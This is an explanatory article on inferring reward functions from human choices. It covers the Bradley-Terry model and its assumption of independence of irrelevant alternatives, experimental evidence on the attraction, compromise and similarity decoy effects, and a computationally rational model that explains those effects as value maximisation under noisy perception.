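# Learning reward functions from human choices with computationally rational choice models

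## How a reward function is inferred from choices, and why the other options matter

Reward learning, also called preference learning, is a family of methods by which a computer system infers what a person values from their choices. The system produces a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person values more. Economists call this a utility function when the choices are one-off. Engineers use these methods because people find complex goals hard to specify. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists handing objects to people, playing Atari games and summarising text among the tasks that machines have learned from human feedback. In the simplest case, the system shows a person a few options, the person picks one, and the system updates its estimate of the utility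 function.

That revision depends on an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. The standard assumption is that the relative odds of choosing either of two options do not depend on what other options are available. This keeps the mathematics simple, but people violate it systematically. For example, adding a third option that hardly anyone picks can lead some people to switch from one of the original two to the other. De Peuter and colleagues replaced the standard assumption with a model from cognitive science that predicts such shifts, and tested whether it gives better estimates of what people value.

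### From choices back to values

For these purposes an option $x$ is a list of attributes, that is, measurable properties such as price, probability or average rating. The options that a person sees together form the choice set. A utility function $f_w$ turns the attributes into a single number, and the utility weights $w$ fix which function a particular person has. The simplest version is a weighted sum,

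$$f_w(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d ,$$

where a large weight on price and a small one on rating describes a bargain hunter.

The learner has no access to $w$. It has a record of choice sets and of the option $y$ that the person took from each. To get from the record to the weights it needs a choice model: a formula or program for $p(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_n, w)$, the probability of each possible choice given the choice set and the weights. With a choice model in hand, Bayes' rule does the rest. Starting from a prior $p(w)$, which states how plausible each set of weights was beforehand, the learner multiplies in the probability of every recorded choice:

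$$p(w \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{l=1}^{m} p\big(y^{(l)} \mid x^{(l)}, w\big).$$

Suppose a traveller chooses between a cheap hotel and a better-rated one. The learner considers only two possibilities, equally likely at the start: the traveller's weights make the cheap hotel better by one unit of utility, or worse by one unit. Under the standard choice model, given below, the traveller takes an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time. If the traveller takes the cheap hotel once, the learner's probability that it is the better option for the traveller rises from 50% to 73%. After three such choices in a row, it is 95%.

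The common shortcut is maximum likelihood, which leaves out the prior and finds the single set of weights that makes the recorded choices most probable. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note that the full Bayesian calculation is often intractable, and that researchers who use neural networks as utility functions usually compute only the maximum-likelihood estimate. They also show that many kinds of human behaviour can be interpreted as choices. A person who demonstrates a task has in effect chosen one course of action from all those they could have demonstrated, and a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over doing nothing. Interpreting behaviour this way requires specifying the alternatives, and assuming the wrong choice set makes the inferred reward less accurate.

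The scheme distinguishes a person's utility function from their choices, although everyday speech treats them as the same thing. The utility function is latent, meaning that only the choices are observed. De Peuter and colleagues use "preferences" only for the utility function. Psychologists often use the word for the choices, so their term "preference reversal" refers to a change in what people pick, whether or not what they value has changed.

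### The Bradley-Terry model and its assumption

Most reward learning uses the Bradley-Terry model. For $n$ options it puts the probability of choosing option $x_i$ at

$$p(y = x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta f(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\beta f(x_j)\big)} .$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow utility. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always take the best option. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, with a parameter he called "playing strength", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Statisticians tend to use the name Bradley–Terry only for comparisons of two options and call the general formula the multinomial logit or Luce's choice model. Work on reward learning often uses one name for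 both.

Only differences in utility matter in this formula. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as Fang and colleagues point out, so absolute levels of value can't be inferred from choices. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every utility, so choices alone don't determine the scale of the utilities either. The calculations below set $\beta$ to 1.

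Dividing the probability of option A by that of option B makes the model's central assumption visible. The two fractions share a denominator, which cancels:

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{\exp f(A)}{\exp f(B)} = \exp\big(f(A)-f(B)\big).$$

The right-hand side of the equation involves only A and B, so the odds between them stay the same whatever else the choice set contains. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes a further consequence, called regularity. A new option adds a positive term to the denominator, so it can only lower the probability of every existing option. In the Bradley-Terry model, each existing option loses probability in proportion to its current share.

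Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, lets a learner pool comparisons of pairs and predict choices from sets that nobody has been shown. But the assumption has long been questioned. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) retell an example from Gérard Debreu (1960) in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. Half of a population prefers red buses to blue ones, and riders are evenly split between the red buses of two manufacturers. The assumption then implies that two thirds of the population will take a red bus when all three buses are on offer, although only half prefer red.

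The bus problem comes from adding up people with different tastes, even if no single rider behaves oddly, and a richer model of taste can repair it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues work with random utility models, a broad family in which the utilities of all the options are drawn at random, possibly with correlations, and the person takes the available option with the highest utility. The Bradley-Terry model is the only member of the family that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. But all of them satisfy regularity, because adding an option cannot make an existing option the highest if it wasn't already. An increase in an option's share when the choice set grows is therefore much harder to explain than the bus problem.

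### Three context effects

A context effect is a change in how often people choose one option relative to another, caused by the other options in the choice set. Three context effects have shaped the field. In each, an experimenter starts with two options that are about equally attractive and adds a third, called the decoy. The decoy is placed to favour one of the original options, the target, over the other, the competitor.

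The attraction effect needs a decoy that is worse than the target on every attribute but worse than the competitor on only some. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, illustrate it with gambles from an experiment by Douglas Wedell. One gamble pays \$12 with probability 0.83 and another pays \$15 with probability 0.67. Both are worth about \$10 on average, and choosing is hard because each is better on one attribute. The decoy pays \$10 with probability 0.78. The \$12 gamble is better than the decoy on both attributes (it "dominates" the decoy), while the \$15 gamble pays more but is less likely to pay. Adding the decoy tends to make people choose the \$12 gamble, the target, more often. A decoy that pays \$13 with probability 0.62 tends to raise the \$15 gamble's share instead, because it is worse on both attributes than that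 gamble only.

In the compromise effect, the decoy is an extreme option that makes the target the middle one. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson offered people cameras that differed in price and quality. People split about evenly between a low-end and a mid-range camera. When a high-end camera was also available, about half chose the mid-range camera and about a quarter chose each of the others. The odds between the original two moved from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of the mid-range camera, the target. This shift violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it does not violate regularity because the target's own share did not rise.

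The similarity effect occurs when a decoy closely resembles one of the existing options. In Noguchi and Stewart's example, one car has better fuel efficiency and another has a lower price. The decoy is a third car with almost the same price and efficiency as the cheaper one. It takes buyers mostly from the cheaper car, so the fuel-efficient car's share rises relative to the cheaper car's. The target here is the option that the decoy does not resemble. Debreu's buses are the limiting case, where the copy is almost perfect.

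The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce any of these effects, whatever the utilities, because each effect changes the odds that the model holds fixed. How large the effects are and when they fail to appear are empirical questions.

### What the decoy does to the inferred utility

When a choice model gets some predictions wrong, the bigger problem for a learner is that the error also distorts its estimate of what the person values. In a hypothetical example from De Peuter and colleagues, people choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee, and 70% choose Paris. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. If we assume that nobody chooses the trip without coffee, the remaining 60% choose Paris.

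Under the Bradley-Terry model the utility gap between two options is the logarithm of the odds between them. The two questions give

$$f(\text{Paris})-f(\text{London}) = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{60}{40} \approx 0.41 .$$

Adding a worse London trip, the decoy, to the options cut Paris's estimated advantage by more than half, although neither city changed and the choosers' values need not have changed either. The model can explain this shift only as a change in the utility gap between Paris and London. It cannot attribute the shift to coffee, because both original trips include coffee and its weight cancels out of the comparison. The model also could not have predicted the result by assigning the decoy a particular utility. If the decoy attracts nobody, the split stays at 70 to 30, and if it attracts a tenth of the choices, Paris gets 63% and London 27%.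 London's rise from 30% to 40% violates regularity, so no random utility model with fixed tastes can explain it.

Collecting more data does not fix this, because the estimate becomes very precise but still depends on the mix of questions the experimenter asked. A maximum-likelihood learner that pools equal numbers of answers to the two questions estimates a gap of $\ln(65/35)$, about 0.62, which matches neither question. If nine out of ten questions include the decoy, the estimate is about 0.45. This is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between the choice model the learner assumes and the way people choose.

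Lowering $\beta$ for the larger set, which treats the shift as noise, doesn't fit the example. It does bring the odds between Paris and London closer together, but it also predicts more mistakes of every kind. A free coffee is worth little compared with a trip abroad, so people careless enough to turn 70/30 into 60/40 should pick London without coffee fairly often. In the example nobody picks it, even though adding it to the set changes how people choose between Paris and London.

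### Irrational, noisy, or rational within limits

Some researchers have concluded from context effects that people do not maximise value at all. Howes and colleagues quote Tversky and Simonson, who held that people "attend to irrelevant aspects of the situation under study", and later authors who inferred that people lack stable preferences. If that were right, reward learning would struggle with any choice model, because there would be no fixed utility function to recover. Most work on reward learning instead assumes that people are optimal apart from random error. Jeon and colleagues justify this assumption formally by deriving the exponential formula as the most random pattern of choice open to someone whose choices are, on average, within a set distance of the best. Random error of this kind makes choices less consistent, but adding a dominated trip to London would not tilt it towards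 either city.

Computational rationality is a different position from both. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, gave it its name and adapted it from bounded optimality, a concept that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had defined for artificial intelligence in 1995. The theorist specifies a machine $M$ with certain limits, such as noisy perception or a small memory, the environments $E$ to which it has adapted, and a utility function $U$ over $h$, the resulting history of observations and actions. Among all the programs $\mathcal{P}_M$ that could run on the machine, the theorist then finds the one with the highest expected utility,

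$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_M} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim (M,P,E)}\big[U(h)\big],$$

and predicts that people will behave as that program does. Someone watching for a faint signal through noise, for example, does best with a threshold that suits the noise and the payoffs, and that threshold still produces misses and false alarms at predictable rates. Against the charge of irrationality, the theory treats such errors as the best that a limited mind can manage. Against the picture of optimality plus random noise, it makes the limits part of the problem being solved, so a person may adapt to them, and the adaptation leaves a systematic pattern in behaviour.

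The theory does not require people to carry out this optimisation in their heads. Lewis and colleagues treat it as the theorist's tool, standing in for evolution, learning or instruction. They also insist that the program be selected without using the behaviour to be explained, so that the behaviour is predicted rather than fitted. The weak point is the machine, because the theorist proposes its limits, and they concede that a different set of limits might account for the same behaviour. For context effects, Howes and colleagues proposed two modest limits, noise in judging what an option is worth and noise in comparing attributes, and argued that a value-maximiser with those limits would be swayed by decoys. On that account, a decoy can change a person's choices while their utility function stays the same, and a learner that models the decoy's effect can allow for it.

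A choice model of this sort is meant to predict people's choices better and to estimate their utility function more accurately, but it could do one without the other. A model that stored a separate Paris–London gap for each choice set would predict both splits perfectly without showing which gap, if either, reflects what people want. A travel agency forecasting its bookings needs the decoy's effect included, whereas a system booking a trip on someone's behalf needs it removed. De Peuter and colleagues tested the two benefits separately. They scored each model on choices it had not been fitted to and, for one dataset, compared the inferred utilities with rankings that people had given independently. The second test needed this separate evidence because a utility function, unlike a choice, can't be observed directly.

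## Experiments on people: when context effects appear and how large they are

A choice model that allows for decoys is more complicated than the Bradley-Terry model, and a learner gains from it only if decoys change people's choices often enough to matter. Psychologists and marketing researchers have measured this since the early 1980s. Most of their experiments concern the attraction effect, in which adding a dominated decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it. When researchers design questions to produce the effect, the decoy usually raises that option's share of choices by five to fifteen percentage points. With other kinds of question, the effect is often smaller and sometimes absent.

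### The first demonstration

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, set out to show that choices can violate regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot increase the share of people who choose an existing one. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two attributes. In one question, a six-pack of beer cost \$1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost \$2.60 and had a rating of 70. A third beer at \$1.80 with a rating of 40 is a decoy for the cheaper one, because it has the same price and a lower rating but still costs less than the expensive beer.

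The researchers tried several positions for the decoy, and later experiments used the same labels for these positions. The beer just described is a range decoy (R), because it extends the range of quality, the attribute on which the target is weak. A frequency decoy (F), such as a beer at \$2.20 with a rating of 50, adds another level to the attribute on which the target is strong. A range-frequency decoy (RF), at \$2.20 with a rating of 40, does both.

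On average, the target's share was about nine points higher among students who saw a decoy than among those who did not, and it was higher in 18 of 24 comparisons. Range decoys raised the share by 13 points, range-frequency decoys by 8 and frequency decoys by 4, though the 4-point gain could be due to chance. Students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time. The average gain varied by product, from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets, but these figures are rough because each share measured with a decoy came from only 33 to 40 students and has a standard error of about eight points.

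Two weeks later, 93 of the students answered the questions again with the decoys removed. The target had 56% of their choices with the decoy and 53% without it, a much smaller difference than the nine points found between groups. Howes and colleagues' summary of the experiment mistakenly attributes the nine-point rise to this retest. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers. If so, context effects may be weaker when a learner repeatedly asks the same person similar questions than when it pools single answers from many people.

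### One person, two decoys

Adding a decoy to a pair also changes the number of options, which could affect choices by itself. Douglas Wedell avoided this in 1991 by always showing three gambles and moving the decoy. Each person saw the same two gambles, for example the likelier \$12 and the less likely \$15, once with a decoy meant to favor the first and once with a decoy meant to favor the second.

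Someone who picks the target both times has switched gambles when the decoy changed. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, call this a target reversal and say it occurred in around 15% to 20% of pairs in Wedell's data. In most pairs, people chose the same gamble both times. In a few, they switched gambles but picked the competitor both times. These competitor reversals indicate how often people switch for reasons unrelated to the decoy, and target reversals were three times as common.

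Wedell also included a control, the R-prime decoy. It too stretches the range of an attribute, but both gambles dominate it, so it gives no reason to favour either. With this decoy, target reversals were no more common than competitor reversals, so neither an extra bad option nor a stretched range is enough to produce the effect. Huber and colleagues had already found that an extreme range decoy worked no better than a moderate one. The effect seems to depend on the decoy being dominated by one option but not the other.

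Hao and Lewis repeated the experiment with 150 students at the University of Michigan, who each answered ten pairs of questions. They then gave another 51 students the same numbers as a choice of rescue plans after a hurricane, so a 40% chance of \$25 became a 40% chance of saving 25 people. The table gives target reversals as a fraction of all reversals, so 0.5 means the decoy had no effect.

| Experiment | R and F decoys | RF decoy | R-prime control |
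|---|---|---|---|
| Wedell, gambles | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Hao and Lewis, gambles | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Hao and Lewis, rescue plans | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The effect replicated for the R and F decoys, with 95% intervals of 0.59 to 0.72 for the gambles and 0.73 to 0.90 for the rescue plans. For the RF decoy with gambles, the interval was 0.47 to 0.67, which is compatible with no effect. The students apparently weighed lives much as others weigh dollars, though Hao and Lewis concede that some may have treated the rescue plans as an arithmetic problem.

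The raw reversal rate overstates the effect. In the replication with gambles, target reversals occurred in 21% to 23% of pairs with R and F decoys, but also in 17% of control pairs, where the decoy favoured neither gamble. A fairer measure is the rate of target reversals minus the rate of competitor reversals. If we exclude pairs in which someone chose the decoy, this difference equals the change in a gamble's share when a decoy that favours its rival is replaced by one that favours the gamble itself. For the R and F decoys, the difference is about 11 percentage points. Switching decoys in this way should change the share roughly twice as much as adding a decoy to a pair, so the replication implies an effect somewhat smaller than the nine points found in 1982.

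In an unplanned analysis of the gambles, Hao and Lewis also found that students with more target reversals chose gambles with a higher average value. They took this as a hint that reversals are part of a sensible strategy. But the target and the competitor were worth almost the same, so nearly all the differences in average value must have come from how often students chose decoys. A pair counts as a target reversal only if the student avoided the decoy both times, so the correlation may show little more than that attentive students avoid decoys.

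### When one option is worth more

The attraction effect is easy to detect when the target and competitor have equal expected values, but a chooser swayed by the decoy then loses no expected value. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, varied the difference in expected value between the two. In their first experiment, 47 people each made 256 choices among gambles worth between 8 and 17 points, with probabilities and prizes shown as grids of coloured squares. The researchers measured how much more often people chose an option when it was the target than when it was the competitor. They found a reliable effect when the two gambles had equal values and when they differed by three points. At differences of six and nine points, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

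A second experiment set the gaps in value between gambles as percentages and presented the gambles in several formats. When sentences described the gambles, the effect was largest for gambles of equal value, smaller when one was worth 20% more or twice as much, and absent when one was worth four times as much. When grids showed the gambles and there was no time limit, a small effect remained even at the largest gap. The results at the larger gaps depend partly on the decision to exclude participants who often chose the decoy, but the result at 20% does not. Decoys can therefore lead people to choose an option worth less on average.

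It is harder to tell how much they lose by this. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that expected value is only a stand-in for utility. A cautious person may find a likely small prize and an unlikely large one about equally attractive, even if the second is worth 20% more on average. That person loses little by switching because of a decoy.

There is still a fairly clear pattern across gaps. Decoys have the most influence on close choices and little on obvious ones. Close choices are also where a learner can find out the most about the exact balance between two attributes, since an easy choice mostly confirms what the learner would have guessed.

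### When people disagree about what counts as worse

More money is better than less, so everyone agrees on which gamble is the decoy. Hao and Lewis chose attributes without such an obvious order for their later experiments. In one scenario, a sheriff must release a prisoner from an overcrowded jail, and the prisoners differ in their motive and in the age of the person they robbed. The researchers first asked 57 students to rank the levels of each attribute, and kept the attributes that more than half ranked the same way.

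They then recruited 475 people online to answer the two versions of each question on separate days. The results varied widely between scenarios. With R and F decoys, target reversals made up 79% of all reversals in a dilemma about injuries from a car accident, but 43% in a choice between laptops and 24% in a choice between boots. The laptops and boots differed in price and in how well the manufacturer treated its workers. Hao and Lewis suspected that the prices were so close that most people based their decision only on the treatment of workers.

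For the next experiment, with 456 people, they widened the price differences, and the figures rose to 93% for laptops and 82% for boots. They also made other changes, such as putting both versions in one session and mixing in unrelated questions, so the prices may not explain the whole rise. Still, decoys clearly did affect a scenario that had seemed immune to them. People switched less overall in this experiment, giving consistent answers in about 80% of pairs, probably because they remembered the first version. Target reversals occurred in about 10% of pairs and competitor reversals in about 5%. Explaining dominance to half the participants beforehand made no detectable difference.

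Personal rankings help explain why reversal rates vary between scenarios. Suppose the target is a man who robbed a child to buy medicine for his own sick child, and the decoy is a man who did the same for his sick parent. For someone who finds the parent's illness the better excuse, these roles are swapped, because the intended decoy dominates the intended target. Hao and Lewis simulated 500 people with rankings taken from the 57 students. The simulation reproduced the differences in reversal rates between scenarios fairly well, but it predicted too few consistent answers.

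Whether an option is a decoy depends on the chooser's utility function, which the learner is trying to infer. Applying the same correction to every question that looks like an attraction question would therefore be wrong for people who rank the attribute levels differently.

### Do the effects survive outside tables of numbers?

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) pointed out that nearly all published demonstrations of the attraction effect describe the options with a small table of numbers, whereas a shopper looks at a television's picture rather than reading that its quality is 7.3. They ran 38 studies to see whether the effect survives in more natural conditions. The effect was significant in four of the five studies that described the options with numbers alone, and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or verbal descriptions. It appeared in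 none of the 27 studies that conveyed at least one attribute without a number, for instance by letting people taste a drink or see the view from a flat.

In one of the tasting studies, researchers added a diluted grape drink to a choice between normal cherry and normal grape, and the share of people choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%. A decoy should raise that share, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

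Their studies of gambles isolate the effect of how probabilities are shown. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of \$197 and a 28% chance of \$516, and for some the researchers added a 23% chance of \$507 as a decoy for the riskier gamble. When the probabilities were given as numbers, the decoy doubled the riskier gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. In a second study with 791 people, the decoy raised the share from 21% to 37% with numbers, but only from 34% to 35% with wheels. In both studies, the two formats gave similar shares when the decoy was present. They differed mainly when it was absent, where the wheel made the riskier gamble more popular, so the wheel also changed how people compared the original two gambles.

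The contrast was larger for television sets. Adding a cheaper set with a much worse picture raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when ratings described the picture quality. When people saw sample images instead, adding the cheaper set lowered the target's share from 53% to 35%. In a larger web version with 4,033 people, the attraction effect appeared again for ratings, but there was no effect in either direction for images.

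Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate several well-known results. In one of the original studies, 59 business students chose between magazine subscriptions. The combined print and web subscription got 72% of choices when the list included a print-only subscription at the same price (the decoy), and 43% when it didn't. Among 256 picnickers who answered the same question, the combined subscription got 23% with the decoy and 26% without it. Another test with about 2,000 web users also found no attraction effect. The researchers concluded that the effect has little practical importance.

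Some of these failures could have occurred even if the effect is real. When a sample splits evenly between cherry and grape, half the people may firmly prefer cherry and the other half grape, and the results of Farmer and colleagues suggest that a decoy would not change either group's choices. People may also have trouble recognising dominance. Huber and colleagues predicted in 1982 that dominance would matter less in complicated choices for this reason.

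Other experiments show that the effect can occur without numerals. Farmer and colleagues found it with their coloured grids. They also asked people to pick the largest of three rectangles, a task in which Frederick and colleagues had reported no effect. They found a small effect when one rectangle was 20% larger than its rival, but none when the two were equal. In *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, sixteen people chose among gambles displayed as pie charts and picked the target 57% of the time and the competitor 41%. Hao and Lewis used verbal levels such as "overnight" and "low" pollution in their ethical dilemmas, several of which produced clear reversals.

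These positive results come mostly from people who made many similar choices in a row, often hundreds, between options with two simple attributes. Frederick and colleagues mostly asked people to make a single choice between options more like real products. The attraction effect therefore does not require numbers, but people do seem to need to notice, attribute by attribute, that one option is worse than another, which a table makes easy. The evidence for the effect is weak for products that people judge as a whole.

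### Decoys in every position

In all these experiments, the researchers placed the decoy where they expected it to work. But when a learner draws its options from a catalogue, the third option could be anywhere relative to the other two. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, come closest to that situation. They asked a large group of people to choose among rental properties that varied in price and quality, and rewarded them for choosing according to their real preferences. They spread the decoys over the whole space of prices and qualities, and measured at each point how the decoy changed the choice between the other two properties.

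The resulting map has a regular structure that extends well beyond the positions of the three classic effects. Dumbalska and colleagues reproduced it with a simple model in which an option's perceived attributes shift away from those of its rivals. A rival slightly worse than the target makes the target look better than it is, as in the attraction effect, while a slightly better one makes it look worse. On this account, the attraction, compromise and similarity effects occur at different positions on the same map, which would explain why their sizes tend to be correlated across people.

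In experiments with gambles, many kinds of decoy shift choices, but some shift them more than others. *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns* reports a change in preference for every decoy position tested. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, dominated decoys shifted choices more than the extreme options that produce the compromise effect. People chose those extreme options in 27% of trials and the dominated decoys in 2%, so a compromise decoy draws choices to itself as well as shifting them between the other two options.

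People also differ in how strongly decoys affect them. Among the sixteen participants in the pie-chart experiment, the target's share ranged from 43% to 72%. An average effect of a few percentage points can therefore hide both people whom decoys barely affect and people whose answers would badly mislead a reward learner.

### How often ordinary questions contain a decoy

A question with only two options has no third option to act as a decoy. With three options, a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how often the attraction arrangement arises by chance. In this arrangement, exactly one option dominates another, and the remaining option neither dominates nor is dominated by either. Suppose each option has two unrelated attributes, and more is better on both. If the three options are ranked on the first attribute, their order on the second is equally likely to be any of six. Two of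 those six orders produce the attraction arrangement, so it appears in one third of randomly drawn sets.

Real catalogues differ from this in ways that lower the figure. Better hotels tend to cost more, and the stronger that link is, the fewer hotels dominate others. This makes sets with no dominated option more common, and those are the sets that can produce compromise and similarity effects. Dominance also becomes rarer with more attributes. If the attributes are unrelated, one option dominates the other in half of all pairs when there are two attributes, but in only one pair in sixteen when there are five. Even when a set contains a decoy, the decoy won't have much influence unless the other two options are close in value, and in a random set they often aren't.

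A modest effect can still bias the estimates if it always pushes in the same direction. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (Cao and Tsetsos, 2022) describes how this can happen in experiments with a distractor, a third option that people cannot choose. If some distractors lie mostly near the better option and others mostly near the worse one, the attraction effect alone can make it look as if the distractor's value mattered. Reward learning can be biased in the same way. If a catalogue holds many mediocre cheap hotels and few mediocre expensive ones, most decoys will favour cheap hotels, and a Bradley-Terry learner will overestimate how much people care about price. If decoys favour each side equally often, their effects will largely cancel on average, though individual answers will still be distorted.

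We can't tell from the laboratory figures which of these cases applies to a given system, because researchers designed the questions to reveal the effect. The system's designers can measure the effect directly by showing people the same two options with different, randomly assigned third options and checking whether the odds of choosing one of the two over the other change.

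## The theory: context effects as value maximisation with noisy perception

In the experiments, decoys changed choices mainly when the other two options were close in value and people could easily see that one of them was better than the decoy. Howes and colleagues explain both conditions by arguing that people can only roughly estimate what an option is worth, so comparing options gives them extra evidence. A decoy adds comparisons, and a person who wants the most valuable option should use that evidence and so be influenced by the decoy.

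### What a dominated option reveals

Suppose someone has to choose between A and B without any idea of what either is worth. As far as they know, the utilities $U_A$ and $U_B$ come from the same distribution, so each option is equally likely to be better. Now add an option D, whose utility comes from the same distribution, and suppose the person can tell only that B is better than D.

There are six ways to rank three options, all equally likely beforehand. Three of them put B above D: B > A > D, B > D > A, and A > B > D. B is better than A in two of those three, so

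$$P(U_B > U_A \mid U_B > U_D) = \frac{2/6}{3/6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

B has won a comparison, which makes it more likely to be a good option. The person has learned nothing directly about A, because it hasn't been compared with anything. Howes and colleagues link this result to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host then opens another door with no prize behind it. The other closed door has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize, because the host could have opened it and didn't.

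The same counting explains Wedell's control decoy, R-prime, which both gambles dominate. If A and B are both better than the decoy D, only the orderings A > B > D and B > A > D remain, so the odds between A and B stay even.

Usually people do have some idea of what A and B are worth. Suppose a rough calculation favours A, and such calculations are right 60% of the time. Without a decoy, A is the better bet. If the person also sees that B is better than D, the comparison gives odds of 2 to 1 for B and the calculation gives odds of 0.4 to 0.6. If their errors are independent, the two multiply:

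$$\frac{P(B \text{ better})}{P(A \text{ better})} = \frac{2}{1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

B now has about a 57% chance of being the better choice, so the person should switch from A to B because of an option they will never choose. The reversal disappears once the calculation is right more than two thirds of the time, because it then outweighs the comparison. This fits Farmer and colleagues' finding that decoys had little or no influence when the gap in value between two gambles was large, since a rough calculation is more reliable when the gap is large.

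The argument works only if the comparison contains information that the calculation lacks. If the person judged B better than D only from their own rough estimates of the two, the judgement would add nothing to those estimates. Howes and colleagues therefore assume that the errors in the two kinds of judgement are at least partly independent. Their reason is that people may calculate and compare at different times or from slightly different perceptions.

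The inference is correct on average over the choice sets that the person expects to meet, but it can be wrong for a particular set. In a typical experiment, the researcher makes A and B equally valuable and then adds the decoy, so the person gains nothing by switching to B. Farmer and colleagues describe such reversals as possibly irrational "locally" and rational "globally". A shop that adds a decoy on purpose exploits the fact that the inference is correct only on average.

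### The full model

The full model is more realistic than the six-ranking argument because it assumes that people compare options one attribute at a time, rather than as wholes. Howes and colleagues worked out the model for gambles, and De Peuter and colleagues later wrote it in a general form for options $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with utility function $f$.

The model starts with the environment, meaning the distribution of options that a person has come to expect. For gambles, Howes and colleagues specify how often each probability and each size of prize occurs, and how strongly the two are correlated. This distribution is the person's prior belief about any new choice set.

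Faced with an actual choice set, the person makes a noisy calculation of each option's utility:

$$\tilde u_i = f(x_i) + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{\text{calc}}^2).$$

The calculation noise $\sigma_{\text{calc}}$ covers every source of error, from misreading a number to multiplying incorrectly. For a gamble that pays $v$ with probability $p$, Howes and colleagues set $f = p^{\alpha} v$. This is the gamble's expected value when $\alpha = 1$, and other values of $\alpha$ represent people giving too much or too little weight to small probabilities.

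The person also makes an ordinal observation for each attribute of each pair of options. For attribute $k$ of options $i$ and $j$, the correct observation is

$$o(x_{i,k}, x_{j,k}) = \begin{cases} \text{lower} & \text{if } x_{i,k} < x_{j,k} - \tau_k \\ \text{higher} & \text{if } x_{i,k} > x_{j,k} + \tau_k \\ \text{equal} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The tolerance $\tau_k$ is the largest difference the person treats as no difference. Howes and colleagues set it to 0.011 for probabilities and 1.1 for prizes, so prizes of \$12 and \$13 count as equal but \$10 and \$12 do not. The ordinal error rate is the small probability that the person's observation is a random pick from the three answers instead of the correct one. Three gambles give six ordinal observations and three calculated utilities.

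Next, the person combines these observations with what they know about the environment to compute the expected utility of each option, $\mathbb{E}[u_i \mid \tilde u, \tilde o]$, where $\tilde u$ stands for the calculations and $\tilde o$ for the ordinal observations. Howes and colleagues computed this by brute force. They drew choice sets from the environment, simulated the noisy observations, and averaged each option's true value over the sets that produced the same observations. This took billions of draws, so using the model for reward learning required a faster method.

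Finally, the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility:

$$y = \arg\max_i \; \mathbb{E}[u_i \mid \tilde u, \tilde o].$$

This last step involves no randomness. Two people with the same utility function, or one person on two occasions, choose differently only because their observations differ. In the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, the randomness enters when the person chooses, and how good an option seems doesn't depend on the other options.

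### How one model produces three effects

A small calculation shows how attribute comparisons can produce the attraction and compromise effects. Suppose a person expects winning probabilities to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and prizes between \$0 and \$40, with no relation between the two. They can compare attributes perfectly but can't calculate at all. If three gambles are drawn at random, the highest, middle and lowest probabilities average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the highest, middle and lowest prizes average \$30, \$20 and \$10. A gamble's expected value, given its ranks, is the average probability for its probability rank times the average prize for its prize rank. In the table, A is always more likely to pay than B, and B has the larger prize.

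| Choice set | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | \$8.89 | \$8.89 | – |
| With a decoy that A dominates | \$15.00 | \$7.50 | \$5.00 |
| With a decoy that B dominates | \$7.50 | \$15.00 | \$5.00 |
| With an extreme decoy that makes B the middle option | \$7.50 | \$10.00 | \$7.50 |

Without a decoy, the person has no reason to prefer A or B. Adding a decoy makes the option that dominates it worth twice as much as the other on average, which is the attraction effect. Howes and colleagues did a similar calculation with bell-shaped distributions and got a reversal. B was worth slightly more than A on average without a decoy, but A was worth more when it dominated one.

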